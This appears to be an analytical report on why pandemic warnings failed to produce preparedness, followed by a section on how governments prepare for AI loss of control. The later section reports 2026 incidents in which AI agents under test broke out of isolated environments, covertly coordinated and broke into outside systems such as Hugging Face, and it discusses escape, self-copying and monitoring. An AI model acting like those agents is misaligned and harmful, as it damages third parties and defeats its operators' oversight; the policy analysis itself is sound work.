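Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, built a model of American counties connected by people's daily travel. They fitted it to reported infections and deaths from 15 March to 3 May 2020 to estimate how fast the virus was spreading in each county as people began to stay at home. They then reran the epidemic in the model with the same slowdown starting earlier.

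In the first version of the paper, a week's head start would have prevented 62 per cent of reported infections and 55 per cent of reported deaths by 3 May, or about 36,000 deaths, and a two-week head start would have prevented about 54,000 deaths. A summary of the paper by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020) gives a range of 46 to 62 per cent for the deaths prevented by the one-week head start. The numbers are large because the epidemic was growing exponentially. If infections double every three days, they grow about fivefold in a week (2^(7/3) ≈ 5), so far fewer people are infected when restrictions begin early.

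The estimate assumes that Americans would have behaved in the second week of March as they did in the third. That is doubtful, because many stayed at home after seeing the news from Italy and New York, and there was less such news a week earlier. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins also pointed out that the model treats all restrictions as one, so it cannot show whether closing schools or banning gatherings helped most. They thought the results applied mainly to densely populated cities. The count also stops on 3 May, so it leaves out later infections. Some people who escaped infection in the spring would have caught the virus the following winter, before most could be vaccinated.

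Other models give results of similar size. Hallett's second report cites an estimate that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. *Synthetic Control, Synthetic Interventions, and COVID-19 spread* (2020) built an artificial New York from places with similar epidemics and found that locking down ten days earlier could have reduced deaths there by over 80 per cent, though it cautioned against taking the precise figure seriously. The agreement between these models is weaker evidence than it looks, because every model of fast early growth will favour early action.

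*Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found a much weaker effect. The timing of an order shifted the peak of cases and deaths by about a day, although regions that acted late did noticeably worse. The study measured when the epidemic peaked, not how many people died, so it does not contradict the others. Acting a week earlier would very likely have saved many thousands of American lives that spring, though the exact number is much less certain.

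### Preparedness as a cause

These models show the value of speed, but a well-prepared government is not always fast. Preparedness saved lives only if it led officials to act sooner or better than they otherwise would have. South Korea's testing law had that effect, but the American laboratories behind the country's score of 98.2 for detection did not, at least in February 2020.

Comparisons between countries cannot establish whether preparation works, because well-prepared countries also tend to be richer, have older populations and record deaths more completely. The comparisons do rule out the idea that a high score on the index is enough to protect a country. But we would expect a weak statistical relationship even if preparation works, because the index combines answers to 140 questions, and only a few of them may matter in a given outbreak.

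Comparing countries also hides preparation that benefits everyone. Years before COVID-19, American government scientists working on MERS had learned how to stabilise the spike protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells, and several of the main vaccines relied on that work. One modelling study estimated that vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths worldwide in their first year of use. People in countries with low index scores were among those saved, which narrows the gap between prepared and unprepared countries in the statistical studies.

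Better evidence would come from following countries that changed their preparations between two similar outbreaks. South Korea is the best available case, but its government and its people both changed many things at once after 2015.

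## Why did the warnings not lead to preparation?

By January 2020 American officials had heard twenty years of public warnings, and HHS had just finished its report on an exercise that exposed many of the coming problems. To explain why so little preparation followed, writers have blamed the vagueness of the warnings, the habits of security officials, fading memories of past outbreaks, the low odds of a pandemic in any one year, or particular leaders. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they imply different things about when governments prepare, so some cases support one more than another.

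### General warnings and specific ones

Dahl compares the pandemic with the attacks on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and on New York and Washington in 2001. In all three cases he finds general warnings that had little effect, not enough specific intelligence until it was too late, and leaders unwilling to act on what they heard.

Naval authorities had predicted an attack on Pearl Harbor almost exactly as it happened. Before the September 11 attacks, Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser, warned about al-Qaeda, and government agencies and scholars held exercises in which terrorists used airliners as bombs. An item in the president's daily brief in the summer of 2001 was titled "Bin Laden Determined to Strike in US", but no agency had described the hijacking plot.

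Erik Dahl thinks general warnings fail because leaders have too many of them. In an interview published by Georgetown University Press (*Erik Dahl*, 2023), he gives the example of the intelligence director's 2019 testimony, in which disease was one danger among many. If a decision-maker had wanted to act on these dangers, he asks, "where would she start?"

The specific information that would have helped in early 2020 had to come mostly from health agencies, which did not have it. Just Security cites a Senate finding that the CDC's surveillance missed at least half of the cases that entered the country in January and February. No federal office was ready to compile the available information, so Johns Hopkins University built the dashboard that people used to follow the outbreak.

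The comparison with Pearl Harbor is less helpful for explaining the shortage of supplies. With a day's notice, a commander in Hawaii could have launched his aircraft and sent ships to sea, but a health secretary cannot build a mask factory even in a month. Dahl's theory therefore explains the slow start of 2020 better than it explains the empty stockpile. On 24 January, the Pentagon's medical intelligence centre put the chance of a pandemic at about even, and the White House asked Congress for money a month later. The theory's explanation of that delay depends more on leaders being unreceptive.

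### Did the intelligence agencies do their job?

Many of Dahl's former colleagues object to the term "intelligence failure". They say they gave the warning and that it was not up to them to decide how to respond. Aki Peritz, a former CIA analyst, argued in the Sun Journal that the pandemic was an intelligence success and a "tremendous policymaking failure". He applied six tests from the sociologist Harold Wilensky, who held that good intelligence is clear, timely, reliable, valid, adequate and wide-ranging.

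Peritz's best evidence is about the people the warnings were meant for. On 24 January, two Senate committees held a briefing on the virus for all 100 senators, and 14 attended. Four days later, Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, told President Trump that the virus would be the biggest national security threat of his presidency.

His case is weaker on timeliness and validity. He relies on press reports that the NSC heard about the virus repeatedly in December, but House investigators later found no intelligence activity before 31 December. He also credits the intelligence agencies with the CDC's confirmation of the first American case, although the CDC is a health agency. He mentions the president's briefing of 23 January but omits the false reassurance it contained.

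Pillar (2020), in *Former CIA Officer*, adds that leaders can have good reasons not to act on a warning. In his view, no president could have won support for invading Afghanistan before the 2001 attacks based on a warning alone. A governor who orders an evacuation disrupts the economy for nothing if the hurricane turns away. This is a fair defence of governors who hesitated to close businesses in March 2020. It is a much weaker defence of the failure to prepare in earlier years, because the government could have bought masks without closing anything.

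Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an intelligence failure. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds no commonly accepted definition. According to Ikani (2024), in *The COVID-19 intelligence failure*, Dahl sets a high standard for the agencies, which he thinks "must be ready to push harder" when leaders ignore them, while some scholars worry that this would draw analysts into recommending policy. The LBJ School's *Intelligence Lessons From COVID* counts policymakers as part of the intelligence system. By that standard, intelligence officers need to do more than be right to succeed, and the national warning system failed in 2020 whoever was at fault. Calling it an intelligence failure therefore does not help to assign blame.

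Ikani reports Dahl's view that a different president would have needed earlier and more specific warning to do better. This is plausible for the first three weeks of January, but less so by February, when the president had specific warnings and, as he told Bob Woodward, understood that the disease was deadly.

### Threats with an enemy

Kenneth Bernard, who opened the first White House office for health security in 1998, believes that defence officials never fully accepted disease as part of their job. In Think Global Health's *Biodefense Leadership and National Security*, he recalls telling the Joint Chiefs of Staff, after the 2001 attacks, that smallpox had killed more people in the twentieth century than all its wars. One of the chiefs replied that the military seemed to have done a pretty good job, but the doctors had not. After the West African Ebola epidemic, the Pentagon's senior coordinator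 told Bernard, with a sigh of relief, that the Pentagon could now get back to its primary mission.

Bernard blames both the public health and national security communities. The abstract of his CISAC talk *Health and National Security* describes them as "tribes" with different priorities. Many health experts fear that security work pushes aside humanitarian goals and individual rights. One of Bernard's examples is the reported use of a health worker as cover in an attempt to get DNA from Osama bin Laden or his family.

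Students of international relations have often made the same distinction. *Human security as biosecurity* quotes an older rule that an issue belonged to security, or "high politics", only if military force was relevant to it. Governments dealt with "low politics", including disease, after high politics. In FPRI's *COVID-19 and Pandemics* (2020), classroom discussions of threats to the United States start with Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, then move on to terrorism. Students then argue about whether pandemics belong on the list.

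In his statement on the House Intelligence Committee study, Adam Schiff wrote that intelligence agencies should stop treating "soft" threats such as pandemics as less important than "hard" ones, and should change their career incentives to match. According to the committee, the preference for hard threats sustains itself because analysts create the demand for secret intelligence and collectors supply what analysts want. When few analysts write about health, collectors gather little on it, and policymakers see no reason to ask for more.

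Schiff added that if a terrorist attack had killed as many Americans as COVID-19, "we would have moved mountains" to prevent another. The best evidence for his claim is the surge in biodefense funding after the anthrax letters, which killed five people.

But Congress also funded preparation for a natural threat when bird flu prompted the influenza programme of 2005, so security institutions do not pay only for threats with an enemy. It may still be harder to sustain funding for natural threats than for defence against the attacks that Project BioShield was meant for.

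Having an identifiable enemy does not guarantee preparation either. Pillar writes that before September 2001 the agencies had named international terrorism, and bin Laden's group specifically, as the leading threat to American security. The country still did not prepare for the attack that came. Bernard's anecdotes are good evidence of how some officers thought, but he has spent much of his career arguing for more attention to the subject, and the anecdotes do not show which budgets would have been larger without the prejudice.

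### Crisis and complacency

In November 2019, weeks before the first reports from Wuhan, a CSIS commission that included six members of Congress published *Ending the Cycle of Crisis and Complacency in U.S. Global Health Security*. The commission thought preparedness was "a tough sell" because its successes happen out of view. Officials who prevent an outbreak have no visible result to point to.

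A chart in the report shows US spending on health security abroad from 2006 to 2020. The regular annual amounts printed on the chart range from about $320 million to $500 million. Congress added $909 million in emergency money for Ebola and $146 million for Zika. Regular funding did not collapse after an emergency, but it did not rise to the emergency level either. The chart excludes spending on American hospitals and the stockpile, where the cuts described earlier were deeper.

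The commission also had a strong economic argument. Even South Korea's small MERS outbreak had cost that country $10 billion to $13 billion. The commission compared the estimated global cost of basic preparedness, $4.5 billion a year, with global losses of up to $570 billion a year from a severe influenza pandemic. Preparedness would pay for itself by preventing less than one per cent of those losses (4.5 ÷ 570 ≈ 0.8 per cent).

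Party politics does not explain why this argument had not led to steady funding. The commission found that support in Congress was "largely insulated from political polarization", and members of both parties had introduced bills on the subject that year.

The cycle mostly describes a pattern. It does not explain why officials who know the pattern repeat it, or how long the effect of an outbreak should last. South Korea still had its emergency testing law less than five years after MERS, while Canada's alert system stopped issuing alerts 16 years after SARS. The White House merged its health directorate about two years after the West African Ebola epidemic ended. COVID-19 killed far more Americans than Ebola, yet OPPR lost its last staff about two years after the federal health emergency ended.

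### Four per cent in two years

One reason officials might repeat the cycle is that neglecting pandemics is usually safe for them. Suppose the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 is 2 per cent in any year, and each year is independent of the last. The chance of at least one in *n* years is then:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If the chance of a pandemic is 2 per cent a year, an official on a two-year posting has a 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4 per cent chance of facing one. Over a four-year presidential term, the chance is about 8 per cent. Each official can therefore reasonably ignore the subject, but if ten in a row do so over twenty years, the country has a one in three chance of facing a pandemic unprepared. Any official who does prepare takes time and money from problems that are already urgent, and a successor will probably get the benefit.

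The figure of 2 per cent is rounded from an estimate by Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. They measured an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by world population. They used records of epidemics from 1600 to 1945 to estimate what share of epidemics reach a given intensity, stopping at 1945 because vaccines and drugs ended many later epidemics. They then combined this share with the number of epidemics that occurred each year from 2000 to 2019. By their estimate, an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 should occur about once in 59 years, a 1.7 per cent chance each year, and one as intense as the 1918 influenza once in 400 years.

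The range of 55 to 64 years is too narrow. It allows for large errors in the historical death counts, but not for the chance that epidemics now follow a different pattern from those before antibiotics. The analysis also leaves out HIV/AIDS, because that epidemic has not ended, and uses reported deaths for COVID-19, about 3.5 million in 72 weeks. The real number was several times higher, which makes the pandemic a rarer event than in the main estimate.

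Marani and colleagues cite modelling in which some countries would have had up to eight times as many COVID-19 deaths without restrictions. An epidemic of that intensity should occur once in 209 years. But they think environmental change could triple the rate at which new diseases emerge. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* disputes that kind of forecast and calls the World Health Organization's claim that epidemics are becoming more frequent "poorly founded". A simple count in *Pandemic Risk Management for Public Health Care Schemes* gives an average of three pandemics a century, though many were milder than COVID-19.

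| Assumption | Per year | Two-year posting | Four-year term | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 without restrictions, once in 209 years | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| COVID-19 by reported deaths, once in 59 years | 1.7% | 3% | 7% | 29% |
| The rounded figure | 2% | 4% | 8% | 33% |
| Three pandemics a century | 3% | 6% | 11% | 46% |
| Once in 59 years, with disease emergence tripled | 5.1% | 10% | 19% | 65% |

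Estimates of the chance of a pandemic within twenty years range from about one in eleven to about two in three, but under every estimate, an official who serves for two years will probably not see one.

Neglecting preparation was still not sensible for the country. Bernard puts the cost of COVID-19 to the American economy at over $4 trillion in two years. Two per cent of that is $80 billion a year, while the CSIS commission asked for an extra $905 million. Preparation would have prevented only part of the loss, but even a small part would have been worth more than the extra spending.

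The low odds of a pandemic cannot be the whole explanation, because they were about the same in 2004, when there was little money for influenza, as in 2005, when there was a great deal. Governments also spend steadily on preparing for other unlikely events. The United States funds missile defence, for example, though no country has ever fired a long-range missile at it. And many members of Congress, who control the money, serve far longer than two years.

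### The leaders of the day

Trump's conduct is the best-documented proposed cause of what happened in February 2020. He heard the warnings and played down the disease in public. Schiff, a Democrat, concluded from this that Trump was responsible for the country's poor outcomes. Dahl, who also criticises the agencies, thinks Trump was much less receptive to warnings about the virus than George W. Bush had been to warnings about al-Qaeda.

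Leaders can also make preparation more likely. Bush asked for the influenza money in 2005, when he could have left the matter to the health department. The intelligence estimate of January 2000 had led to nothing comparable, which would be hard to explain if it made no difference who was president.

Trump's choices cannot explain the shortages, however, because most of the shortages began before his presidency. The stockpile had been short of masks since 2009, and Bush and Obama had each closed a White House office for epidemics. Officials also prepared badly or reacted slowly in Britain under a Conservative government, in Canada under a Liberal one, and in China under a one-party state. Dahl makes the same point about American states, where governors and health officials make many of the most important public health decisions and often acted late.

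Many governments failed, but to different degrees, and some of the difference was probably due to their leaders. However, blaming one president implies that the problem will end when he leaves office, when in fact it existed before he took office.

### Cases that separate the explanations

The explanations agree about most of the American record, so the useful cases are those where they disagree.

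| Case | Supports | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The attacks of 2001, after general warnings about a known enemy | Dahl's view of general warnings | The idea that an enemy is enough to bring preparation |
| The influenza programme of 2005 | A recent scare and a receptive president | The need for an enemy; low odds as the main cause |
| Missile defence | The preference for enemies | Low odds as the main cause |
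| Masks not replaced after 2009 | The cycle of crisis and complacency | Trump's choices as the main cause |
| South Korea's tests in early 2020 | The memory of a recent outbreak | Lack of early warning as the main cause |
| The White House in February 2020 | Unreceptive leaders | Lack of specific warning as the main cause |

South Korea is the most informative case for Dahl's theory. Its officials approved a test much faster than American officials did, although nothing suggests that they had better secret intelligence from Wuhan. They had a law that set out what to do, and a recent disaster had made them take the news seriously. This supports Dahl's point about receptivity, but it also suggests that a working procedure for approving tests would have helped the United States more than additional spying.

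The influenza programme is harder to classify because Bush acted on something between a strategic and a tactical warning. H5N1 had killed people but had not caused a pandemic, and it still has not. If leaders respond to warnings of this kind, analysts could prompt more preparation by pointing to a small outbreak abroad than by issuing another general forecast. Such a warning can also come early enough to build factories. The programme fits the cycle only if a frightening outbreak in another country counts as a crisis.

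Events since 2025 fit the cycle better than the idea that security institutions favour threats with an enemy. The staff cuts that the Atlantic Council criticised affected work on deliberate biological attacks as well as pandemics. If having an enemy were what mattered, we would expect a White House that lost interest in pandemics to keep its specialists in biological attack. However, one administration's general wish for a smaller NSC staff would also explain the cuts.

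## How do governments now prepare for loss of control of AI?

Before 2020, officials preparing for a pandemic could learn from earlier ones, such as those of 1918 and 2009, and from smaller outbreaks such as SARS. Officials preparing for loss of control of AI have much less to learn from, but since the summer of 2026 they have been able to study a few small cases in which AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into outside computer systems without being told to. By December the US government had responded with a task force, a voluntary agreement with AI companies and a list of recommended practices. A California law and a European Union code of practice already explicitly mentioned loss of control.

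### The incidents of 2026

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how they had communicated and collaborated beforehand.

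At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Another case became public in October. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August.

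These cases were mild because the companies could apparently stop the agents once they knew what was happening. But the public learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, and of Anthropic's break-ins from Anthropic about three months after the first one. In August, members of Congress demanded urgent action, and the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models. It did not publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check whether it covers agents that leave their test environment.

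### Do official documents name the risk?

Since the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration has called AI "super intelligence", which is why many of the new offices have that phrase in their names. The table lists the main American documents and bodies.

| Document or body | Main concern | What it covers on control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Strategy, 2025 | American leadership in technology | Nothing in its list of core interests |
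| Annual threat assessment, March 2026 | Rivals, especially China | A warning about autonomy in warfare |
| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Faster adoption by the armed forces and intelligence agencies | The government's own systems must be controllable |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Self-policing by companies | Models that enter computer systems unexpectedly |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | American leadership, with some work on risks | One part of a report due from science advisers |
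| Guidance from three agencies, October 2026 | Incidents in training and testing | A definition of a "control incident" |
| Justice Department task force, October 2026 | Misuse by foreign states and criminals | Nothing in its stated purpose |

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told the House Intelligence Committee that the law required her to present the 2026 threat assessment (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, Gabbard, 2026). According to *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026), AI appears beside quantum computing in the part on technological challenges.

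In the passages that Defense One (2026) quotes, the analysts mostly discuss competition. They describe China's talent, data and government funding, and how other powers' progress challenges American advantages. They also warn that AI needs careful engineering to reduce the dangers of its autonomy before armed forces deploy it widely, which comes close to loss of control but concerns war. The agents that attacked Hugging Face four months later belonged to an American company that was testing them.

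The last of the five core foreign policy interests in the 2025 White House strategy is that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, should "drive the world forward". The June 2026 memorandum, which is more relevant to control, orders the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to make sure that the systems they field are steerable and controllable and that someone is accountable for them (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). It covers the government's use of AI but not what companies do in their own laboratories.

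### Who is responsible in Washington?

On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor as Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. He leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Clayton said that Trump had insisted on American primacy, and that "the risk of not being first is high".

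The charter still gives the group some work on incidents. It must review AI risks and how the government currently learns of breaches, and recommend how to strengthen the federal response under existing legal authority, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the group asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

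The group has 120 days to make its recommendations. If that period began with the October meeting, it ends on 12 February 2027. Attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

Putting the intelligence chief in charge would give a warning about loss of control a short route to the president. It also creates a conflict, because Clayton oversees the analysts who assess the dangers of AI while he leads a policy meant to keep the United States ahead in building it. Intelligence agencies usually avoid making policy because it could bias their assessments.

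Several other offices have a share of the work:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, has a centre for AI standards and testing. It opened under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) has a Super Intelligence Security Center.
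- The Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November but said that its mission and programmes would stay the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

Congress has also told the Pentagon to plan for AI systems more advanced than any that exist. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the department to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026 to work out how it should adopt and oversee such systems, and to report by the end of January 2027.

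### Is there a plan, and has anyone rehearsed it?

The closest thing to an American response plan is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published on 16 October. It gives companies ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while they train and test AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the operator's means of oversight. If an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving, the agencies count its actions as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

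The agencies expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. They advise companies to give each agent only the access it needs, to route its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and to build ways to stop it quickly. After an incident, a company should shut the agent down, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence. Before restarting, it should check that its improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. If the incident happened in training, the company also has to avoid teaching the model to hide such behaviour better. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the guidance the first government effort of its kind.

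The practices are sensible and fit the summer's incidents well. However, they mostly cover what companies should do inside their own systems, so they do not amount to a government plan. They do not specify which department would be in charge if an agent copied itself to servers in several countries, or who could order a data centre to disconnect. The agencies also left a severity scale for later work, so the document does not define when a company's problem becomes a national one. The federal government may have a plan for that situation, but it has not published one.

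The agencies recommend that companies run drills. The government has run some too. In 2024, CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI security with companies and other agencies, but they dealt with attacks on AI systems rather than control incidents, in which the AI system itself causes the problem.

### What companies have promised and what the law requires

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

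A meeting on 3 December produced the first deadlines. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce how it will ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

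The promise about unexpected access closely fits the Hugging Face attack, so the accord addresses loss of control without using the term. Its weakness is enforcement, since companies hire their own auditors and break no law if they miss a deadline. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

Federal incident reporting is at a similar stage. The task force's leaders warned companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and Clayton said they were considering making reports mandatory. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official among them, is to build a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches and hacks. For now, NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to meet their existing legal duties on cybersecurity and then volunteer information about what the AI agent did and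 why.

California has gone further with Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, which requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

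Suppose an agent escapes from a test, breaks into another company's servers and copies some files, but nobody is hurt. California's law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so that clause would not apply. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The company might therefore have to report the deception, if there was any, but not the break-in itself. The federal guidance clearly treats the same event as a control incident, but reporting it as one is optional.

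An American developer could soon have at least six places to report to: California's emergency office, New York's regulator, CISA, the NIST centre, the NSA centre and Michael's new system. Nobody has said publicly which of them would alert the others.

The Justice Department may complicate states' efforts to regulate AI. A memorandum of 13 October set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate prosecutions and prevent misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will also take over the work of a unit that the department announced in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court.

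The federal guidance may have some force even without new laws. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the ten practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance forms and lawsuits. That would give companies a financial reason to follow the practices, though the financial consequences would mostly come after something had gone wrong.

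### The European Union, Britain and China

The EU has the most developed legal duties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to do this and lists loss of control as one of those risks, as Stix and colleagues note. Developers that sign the code must make an initial report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days, and of a serious cybersecurity breach within five. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company's systems. Signing is voluntary, but the Act also binds developers that do not sign, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

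Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests leading models before and after release and studies ways to keep them under control. No British law requires companies to give the institute access to their models, so it relies on agreements with them.

Britain's 2023 National Risk Register classed AI as a chronic risk, a continuing challenge that gradually weakens security or the economy. It listed disinformation and lost competitiveness as examples of the harm AI could do. Unlike pandemics, AI had no entry with a reasonable worst case, so the register contained no scenario in which a system escapes control.

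Chinese officials have more readily discussed AI as a possible source of emergencies. The national emergency response plan, revised in early 2025, mentions AI security along with hazards such as epidemics and cyberattacks. At a Politburo study session that April, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. A framework that a Chinese standards committee published in 2024 describes the possibility of AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself and trying to seize control from humans. A foreign reader cannot tell from these texts what an agency would do in an emergency, or whether anyone has practised it.

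On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents, Axios reported. Four days later, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews. The two positions are compatible, because a government can warn a rival about an escaped system without agreeing to common rules. The channel's usefulness will depend on whether either side admits an incident quickly, and both would have commercial and military reasons to wait.

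### What researchers find missing

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, reviewed preparations in July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face attack. It found that governments and companies had no common framework for analysing the risk and did not agree on the best warning signs. Detection depended mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Models that anyone can download and modify might not be monitored at all.

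The RAND team also found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Ordinary cybersecurity tools might not contain an advanced system, particularly if it had gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed. The team recommended a shared definition, regular exercises, whistleblower protection and tracking of computing resources, and said governments should consider mandatory reporting.

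The United States has since adopted a definition, and some jurisdictions require reports. The federal guidance still doesn't include the threshold. Independent checking will soon increase if the companies keep their promise to hire auditors.

Stix and colleagues explain that without a usable definition of loss of control, officials may raise the alarm over minor events and lose credibility, or fail to recognise an early sign of a serious one. They borrow a threshold from the government's Strategic National Risk Assessment, which uses economic damage to decide what counts as a national-level event, and call anything below it a "deviation". The incidents of 2026 were probably deviations, judging by what the companies have disclosed.

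Official definitions of loss of control still differ. The EU code allows for control to be regained, while the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by many governments, limits the term to cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The American definition of a control incident sets a much lower threshold, covering any significant breach of the operator's limits. Last summer's events might include several incidents under the American definition and none under the international report's.

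Because researchers understand little about which abilities make a model dangerous, Stix and her co-authors advise organisations to limit where they use it, what tools it can reach and what it has permission to do with them. An agent that answers customers' questions may need to read their orders but has no need to issue payments. Stix and her co-authors still expect competition to push companies to grant AI systems ever more access, until a single malfunction could cause loss of control, so they want emergency plans that governments can put into effect easily. Their forecast is a theoretical argument, and they attach no probabilities to it.

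*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) focuses on what happens after control is lost, which Gruetzemacher thinks researchers have neglected in favour of prevention. He divides recoverable cases into accidents and adversarial ones. For accidents, such as many trading systems reacting to each other too fast for people to intervene, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading in a falling stock market. An adversarial system works against the response, so he says officials need to authorise a series of escalating steps in advance.

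The steps begin with monitoring the system more closely and isolating it, continue with shutting down networks and denying it computing power, and end with cutting off electricity. Gruetzemacher accepts catastrophic damage at the last stage if the alternative is human extinction. Even a successful shutdown only contains the system. It could have left dormant copies on other machines, so officials must eliminate it before they restore service. He wants governments to strengthen food, medicine and power supplies in advance, which would make a shutdown less deadly and leaders more willing to order one.

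Gruetzemacher argues that these investments are politically easier than slowing AI development. That may be true of circuit-breakers, which markets and nuclear plants already have. Reserve supplies for a national blackout would cost far more, and governments would have to keep funding them through many budgets without an incident. He also leaves detection and verification out of his framework, although he calls both crucial. Officials would need both before they could use the upper steps, because no leader is likely to cut a country's power without good evidence that an AI system is out of control.

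## What does the pandemic record imply for AI loss-of-control risk?

The history of pandemic preparation suggests an argument about AI:

1. Twenty years of general warnings did not by themselves lead officials to build the capacity that a pandemic would require.
2. White House offices for epidemics closed or emptied when a president had no wish to keep them.
3. Security institutions ranked threats without an enemy below threats with one.
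4. Experts warn about loss of control of AI in similarly general terms, the offices that deal with it are young, and there is no enemy behind it.
5. Security institutions will therefore probably prepare too little for it.

This is an argument by analogy, so its conclusion could be false even if everything above is true. The argument holds only if the shared features helped cause the failure before 2020, and if AI has no other features that would make governments behave differently.

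### Warnings, offices and enemies

The claim about warnings is well supported only for general warnings. The 2005 influenza programme got funding quickly once President Bush could point to a specific virus that was killing people in Asia.

There have been many general warnings about AI. *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, by the AI policy researcher Akash Wasil in Georgetown Security Studies Review, cites a statement, signed in 2023 by the heads of several AI companies, that governments should take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Taking AI as seriously as pandemics turned out to be a low standard, because two years later the White House pandemic office had no staff.

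The incidents of summer 2026 were more like the bird flu of 2005, because officials could name the systems involved and the organisations those systems had broken into. Federal agencies published guidance three months after Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked, which is faster than the pandemic record would suggest. But the guidance is voluntary, and the government has announced nothing comparable to the funded programme of 2005.

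Offices for AI have so far changed their purpose instead of closing. The Trump administration kept the US AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name. A president who is enthusiastic about AI may keep an AI office fully staffed but have it work on something other than control. That is harder to notice than a pandemic office emptying under a president who is uninterested in pandemics.

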